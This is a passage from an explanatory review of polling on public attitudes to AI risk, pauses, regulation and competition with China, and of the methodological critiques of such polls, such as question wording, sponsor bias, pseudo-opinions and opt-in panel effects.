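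Pollsters responded with new questions. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life…* (2026) offered the answers "realistic" and "unrealistic". Someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who is nearly certain could both reasonably choose "realistic", so the result isn't directly comparable with Ipsos' 19%, which counts only those who think extinction is likely.

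About two-thirds of US respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to a news-agency report in The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll with a similar finding, perhaps the same poll. Seeing a moderate risk is a judgement about likelihood, which people can make without being terrified.

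The figures are higher still when the question is about catastrophe in general. TIME cites an earlier AIPI finding that 83% of Americans believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. Respondents only had to think such an event was possible, and a catastrophe need not kill everyone.

### Pausing, banning and slowing down

After the open letter of March 2023, YouGov asked Americans in three ways whether they supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. Support ranged from 58% to 61%, and opposition from 19% to 23%. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and one included a short case against a pause. Rethink Priorities tried to be more neutral, writing that "some" technology leaders had signed and describing the opposing view of others. It estimated 51% support and 25% opposition.

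The opposing view alone probably didn't lower support by nine points, because YouGov's version with a counterargument still got 60%. More people in Rethink Priorities' poll took no side, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure. Among those who took a side, support was 67%, compared with 74% in YouGov's version with the counterargument. The remaining seven-point gap could be due to the less impressive list of signatories or the different panels. All four versions found at least twice as much support as opposition.

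Public First asked about banning all new AI research with no end date, which is a far bigger step than temporarily halting one kind of development. Its low figures (20% in 2023, and 17% for an immediate ban in 2024) therefore do not necessarily conflict with support for a pause. In the 2024 poll, Dupont and colleagues also found that about half of Britons were open to a ban at some point, and more than a third wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, about twice the share who wanted an immediate ban.

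The alternatives on offer make an even bigger difference. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe and each of two alternatives (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). 63% chose the ban over no regulation, and 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. So at least 42% of voters preferred the ban to no regulation but didn't prefer it to standards.

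Other American polls fit the same pattern. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter, asked about an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. According to Common Dreams, Data for Progress asked likely voters in September 2026 about a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Quinnipiac University instead asked people to choose among four options for AI companies, including stopping and slowing down.

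| Survey | Proposal | What else people could choose | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Pause until proven safe | Not supporting it | Just under two-thirds |
| Common Dreams | Pause, plus a ban on superintelligence | Not agreeing | More than two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban more powerful systems until proven safe | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
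| Quinnipiac University | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, among others | 30% |

About two-thirds of Americans choose to stop when the only alternative is carrying on without new rules, but between a fifth and a third do when they can also choose standards or a slower pace. Campaigners who cite the larger figures as support for a halt are therefore counting many people who would be content with weaker measures. Most of the people who don't choose a halt still want limits, which opponents leave out when they cite the smaller figures. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% chose slowing down, so 77% wanted AI companies either to stop or to slow down.

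The Data for Progress question also combined two measures, so someone who wanted a pause but no ban on superintelligence had no good way to answer it.

Some polls ask whether AI is moving too fast, without naming any policy. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of Americans thought it was in 2023, while 30% were content with the pace, 2.5% found it too slow and 19% were uncertain. When AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on a random panel from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% found it too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

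Much of the apparent 15-point rise comes from a fall in the share of people with no view. Among those who chose one of the three speeds, 60% answered "too fast" in 2023 and 66% did in 2026. That six-point difference could reflect three years of progress in AI, the warnings of that September or differences between the samples.

AP-NORC's 64% is also 13 points below the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll from the same month. Part of the gap may be because Quinnipiac's "stop" option mentioned evaluating safety, which gave people a reason to choose it. More detail doesn't always increase support for caution, though. In an AIPI poll, 72% wanted AI to slow down both with and without a longer explanation, but the share who wanted it to speed up rose from 8% to 15% with the longer explanation.

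### Competition with China

In 2024, Public First asked respondents to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if this meant slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead. Dupont and colleagues found that 43% chose responsible development, 39% chose the frontier and 18% were undecided. In a sample of 2,000, a four-point lead is at the edge of what chance could produce. The arguments for each side were also about equally persuasive, and every party and age group was divided.

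(At least one of the comments printed with these results argues that the United States must be first in AI. The quotations may therefore include some from the firm's American polls.)

AIPI found far more support for caution among American voters in June 2024. According to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But AIPI described the careful option as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters who feared China could choose it for that reason. Nothing in that option suggested that China might get ahead.

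A second question in the AIPI poll asked whether the US should use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, or build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. Support for the cautious option fell to 50%, and 23% chose speed. Even then, the cautious option didn't mean losing to China, because the US would use its lead to restrain every country.

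Caution can remain popular even when a poll question mentions China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The question wording included China as a reason for speed, but didn't state that careful development would let China win.

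Most people still support AI regulation when the only drawback mentioned is slower development. Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. About 80% said yes, 9% preferred speed and 11% were unsure. In the King's College London survey of April 2026, 66% of Britons wanted close regulation even if it slowed innovation.

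That British result is the closest comparison for Public First's 43%. In both questions, choosing caution meant accepting slower progress, but in Public First's it also meant accepting that China might lead. The 23-point difference is a rough upper estimate of how much the prospect of China leading reduces support, since the surveys were two years apart and regulation is not quite the same as responsible development.

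American polls suggest a similar but perhaps smaller effect. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, with almost no difference between the parties. Support for limits weakened when the group raised the possibility of China becoming the world leader, but rapid development remained a minority position.

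Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even if it might mean giving up America's advantage. In the firm's earlier survey of 2,299 registered voters, in March 2025, a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. So mentioning a loss to competitors doesn't automatically produce an even split like the one in Public First's poll.

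Americans do care who leads in AI. In the same March 2025 survey, a majority wanted the US to keep its lead and to slow China's AI development. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a similar view, and AIPI's 2024 poll found 63% in favour of making it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Many voters want both strict rules and an American lead. Unless a forced-choice question makes them believe they can't have both, it doesn't measure which one they would give up.

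## Criticism of AI polling and the pollsters' replies

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) judged polls about AI risk "not particularly useful yet" for understanding how people think about the subject in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI with the same title as Public First's reports. The review draws partly on AI SHARE, a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023 that a Purdue University lab developed with researchers at other American universities. Most of the questions did not belong to a set that measured the same attitude in several ways. Much the same team was more confident about regulation, writing in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) that surveys consistently find more support for it than opposition.

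The review's statistics on method describe academic research better than commercial polling, because 92% of the surveys behind them were academic.

### Pseudo-opinions

Rethink Priorities raised the possibility that its own April 2023 survey had recorded pseudo-opinions. Because AI was complicated and probably new to most respondents, Rethink Priorities began qualitative research to find out whether its questions had drawn out meaningful attitudes.

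Most people say they know little about AI. In 2023, Ipsos found that 4% of UK adults said they knew a lot about it and 21% a fair amount, while 74% said they knew a little, knew nothing or had never heard of it. A year later, 31% told Public First that they could explain how modern AI models work. In the same poll, Dupont and colleagues found that 40% were unaware that leading AI labs were trying to create a superintelligence, so some respondents had probably only just heard of this when they judged whether it was a good idea.

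People can hold a meaningful view on regulating AI without knowing how it works, just as they can want medicines tested without knowing any pharmacology. A better test is whether they can give reasons for their view. In 2023, respondents who treated human and AI learning differently usually gave the reason that humans and computers are different. This seemed unconsidered to Dupont and colleagues, but it could also be a principle that respondents sincerely held and had never needed to spell out.

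Some survey respondents claim knowledge they don't have. Dreksler, Law and colleagues cite an Ipsos poll in which 12% said they knew at least a fair amount about a politician whom Ipsos had invented. A "don't know" option lets respondents avoid this, but only 11% of the questions in AI SHARE had one. Public First offered one on some of its hardest questions, and 18% used it when asked to choose between leading in AI and developing it responsibly.

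Pollsters can reply that their results hold up when they change the wording or repeat the survey. In four versions of the pause question, for example, support was at least twice as high as opposition. But totals can also stay stable when many respondents have no view. If 40% of respondents answer at random, and 60% of them support a proposal each time, they add 24 points to its support in every survey, even if individuals keep switching sides. To detect this, a pollster would have to ask the same people twice and count how many changed their answer.

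Repeating a question can also make a belief look settled and hide how much the wording matters. Public First found that 21% of UK adults in 2023 and 20% in 2024 thought human-level AI already existed. When three American surveys in 2023 asked whether AI was already smarter than humans, the results were 6%, 10% and 22%, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023).

Rethink Priorities has a stronger reply, because it checked whether people's answers were consistent. People who worried more about AI, expected more harm from it or thought extinction more likely were more inclined to support a pause. Random answers wouldn't produce that pattern, although a habit of choosing high numbers on every scale could produce some of it. Worry and the perceived likelihood of extinction were not robustly linked to support for an FDA-style regulator.

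People may also hide their real opinions. Rethink Priorities asked respondents what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. Respondents may have been embarrassed to admit the belief or may have overestimated how common it was.

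Different ideas of what "AI" means could also explain some of the inconsistency. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a survey that repeated an earlier poll with 500 US adults and added AI-assisted interviews. Respondents were thinking of different things when asked about "AI". Someone who likes a translation app and dreads autonomous weapons can sincerely give opposite answers to two questions about "AI".

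### Salience

In April 2023, 72% of US adults told Rethink Priorities that they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. Fewer than 10% worried a lot. Rethink Priorities had no figures for other subjects, so its result doesn't show that people worried less about AI than about, say, crime.

Public First did make that comparison in Britain a month earlier. Dupont and colleagues found that 49% were worried about AI over the next fifty years, compared with 83% for a major international war, 79% for nuclear war, 78% for terrorism and 77% for climate change. AI Impacts, citing Gallup, reported that less than 1% of people in the United States considered AI the most important political issue that year. Even AIPI conceded at its launch that AI was less salient than other political topics, because AI's effects had so far been moderate.

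Workers have become more worried about their own jobs since then. YouGov regularly asks them whether they worry that their type of job could be automated in their lifetime. Dreksler and colleagues report that the share who were fairly or very worried rose from 18% in 2019 to 28% in early 2025 in Britain, and from 23% in 2021 to 31% in the United States. With about 1,000 British and 500 American workers in each wave, both rises are larger than chance would normally produce.

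By January 2026, most Americans said they were willing to vote against candidates over their positions on AI, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026). The institute had campaigned against federal plans to block state AI laws, but it tried to word its questions neutrally. Several respondents complained that the survey was biased in favour of the AI industry. Their complaints suggest that at least some of the public feels strongly, though people who comment on surveys are unlikely to be typical.

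None of this shows how AI ranks among voters' issues in 2026. People can say they would punish a candidate over AI and still vote based on prices or immigration. The Fox News poll in which 77% called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent doesn't rank AI either, since respondents could find several other issues just as urgent. Gallup avoids this by asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list.

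People can hold real opinions on a low-salience issue, but those opinions are less likely to decide an election and perhaps easier for a campaign to change.

### Sponsors and their questions

In its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI openly described its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation. AIPI therefore goes into each poll with a preferred result.

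YouGov conducted AIPI's first poll, interviewing 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July 2023. Using an outside pollster gave some protection against errors or bias in sampling and counting. It gave less protection against slanted questions, because sponsors often help to write them, and AIPI did not say in its announcement who had written these. By 2026 AIPI was conducting polls itself through web panels, while its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, built support for a policy agenda.

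AIPI's money comes from people who share its concerns. In a funding appeal, *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, it reported receiving about $2.3 million over twelve months from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and individual donors. The two grants it listed from the fund total $1.635 million. Its base budget for 2026 was $3.87 million, about a quarter of it for polling, research and events.

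Public First's partner for its 2024 UK report was the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation and raise productivity. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI*, which announced the results, describes the survey as Public First's work "in partnership with" the Center, wording that leaves unclear who paid. Public First named no client for its 2023 report, so it may have paid for that poll itself.

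The partnership's influence is more visible in the headline than in the poll's answers. In the 2024 poll, 39% expected AI to make society better and 31% worse, which supports the headline's positive wording. But the same announcement also reported that 70% wanted AI companies held legally liable for harm, a result the industry probably didn't want.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, called the AI Policy Institute a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and added that Public First and Rethink Priorities "may have agendas too". It gave no example of a slanted question from Public First. Other pollsters have drawn more detailed criticism, especially in a dispute over a Californian bill.

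The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of advanced AI to run safety tests and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% support among Californians in July 2024. Respondents read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents expected red tape and expected companies to leave. AIPI (2024) also described opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents' case less appealing.

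A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo SB 1047* (2024), found the reverse. Its respondents read just before giving their opinion that burdensome regulations like SB 1047 could drive investment and jobs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it a "manipulative push poll question" about "a made-up bill", according to The American Prospect. A push poll question is written to change opinion instead of measuring it. By then AIPI had found 65% and 70% support in further polls.

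AIPI answered criticism of the earlier polling by writing a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. The results appeared in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll on SB 1047, 2024 | Who shaped the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | AIPI | 59% | 20% |
| August | California Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
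| September | AIPI and Dean Ball | 62% | 25% |

Support did not fall after a sceptic helped to write AIPI's question, which suggests that unfair wording had not produced the July result. However, the new version still mentioned biological weapons, and it put the supporters' case last, whereas the July version had put the opponents' case last. Support also shrank as AIPI told respondents more. After reading a fuller set of arguments, 54% sided with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. When the poll named prominent people and groups on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%.

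The 34-point gap between the August and September results is good evidence of pseudo-opinions about this bill. Few Californians probably knew what was in it, so they relied mostly on the description in the question. It would be a mistake to cite any of these polls as the settled view of California's voters. Support for regulating AI in general has been much steadier.

ITIF has itself accused another pollster of bias. Its *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticised a Blue Rose Research survey that asked people to choose between helping American workers and letting tech companies profit while eliminating jobs. Respondents also saw a political advert claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF found no credible basis for that figure. These are serious objections to the survey as a measure of opinion, but its stated purpose was to find which messages increase support for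 Democrats, and campaigns often test exaggerated messages.

ITIF also objected that Blue Rose led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and gave less prominence to the near-even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%). ITIF pointed out that choosing a headline is an editorial decision, and it also made such a decision when it announced the Public First poll.

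### What British Polling Council membership means

Public First's membership of the British Polling Council offers some protection, mostly by making its work easier to check. The council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires members' published reports to include the client, the interview dates, the method, the population represented, the sample size and the area covered. Where practical, members should also publish the full question wording.

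Public First's 2023 report met the rules on dates, method and sample size. Both editions omit the 2024 poll's sample size, but ITIF's announcement gives it as "over 2,000 UK adults". Public First may have published the 2024 poll's dates elsewhere.

The British Polling Council explains in *Making A Complaint* that it has no remit to police methods and does not take up complaints about question wording or sampling. Members may not use their membership as a mark of quality. According to a Council record from 2015, a firm can join only if it polls for more than one client and is not a "proselytising organisation". An advocacy group such as the AI Policy Institute would probably fail the second condition.

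### Opt-in panels and the habit of agreeing

Of the surveys whose sampling Dreksler, Law and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without quotas or weighting. The second figure is worrying, but it doesn't apply to Public First, YouGov or AIPI, which all weight their results.

Even after weighting, a sample may include too many people who are comfortable with technology. In Ipsos's probability panel, workers who had never used generative AI were 30 points more likely than weekly users to see it as a risk to society. A sample with ten percentage points too many weekly users and ten too few non-users would therefore understate the share who see that risk by about 3 points. The same sample could overstate worry about extinction, because YouGov found that Americans who used AI were more worried about it ending humanity.

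Two British surveys from 2023 suggest that the bias was small on at least one broad question. The Office for National Statistics, which selects respondents at random, found that 14% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 28% thought the opposite. An online survey of 4,225 people that August, which CDEI commissioned for the government tracker, found a similar balance, with 14% positive and 25% negative.

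Results on regulation are also close, even though Public First asked whether an MHRA-style agency was a good idea and NatCen asked who should be responsible. Public First found 62% support for the agency. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?* reports that 58% of the public wanted an independent regulator to ensure AI is used safely. NatCen runs the British Social Attitudes survey, which recruits people from randomly chosen addresses.

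The government tracker's telephone interviews with digitally excluded adults don't reach the much larger group who use the internet every day but would never join a survey panel. Random selection can reach both groups if people respond.

Opt-in panels also attract some people who rush through surveys for the reward. The Pew Research Center has found that these bogus respondents tend to answer "yes" or "approve" whatever the question. Dreksler, Law and colleagues cite Pew's estimate that 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources give bogus, positively skewed answers. Sincere respondents can show a similar bias, called acquiescence, often because agreeing is easier or more polite than objecting.

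The effect depends on how popular the answer is. If a share *b* of the sample approves of everything and a share *t* of the others genuinely approves, the poll will find

*b* + (1 − *b*) × *t*.

If *b* is 5%, Public First's 62% support for a regulator would fall to 60% among genuine respondents, which is still a majority. Its 20% support for a ban on AI research would fall to 16%, and a result of 10% for some stranger proposal would fall to about 5%. Bogus answers are therefore a much bigger problem when measuring small minorities with startling views than when measuring the large majorities who want AI regulated.

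Pollsters can remove some of these people. Rethink Priorities began with 2,523 respondents and kept the 2,444 who consented, completed the survey and passed its attention checks. Forced-choice questions also help, because they don't ask respondents to agree with a single statement. King's College London used one and still found a clear majority for close regulation.

"Select all that apply" questions have the opposite bias. Dupont and colleagues warned of this bias in the 2023 question on what AI could already do, so the 27% who thought AI could create a funny new joke may be an underestimate. If Public First's list of emotions worked the same way, more than 17% of Britons may have been scared of AI that spring.
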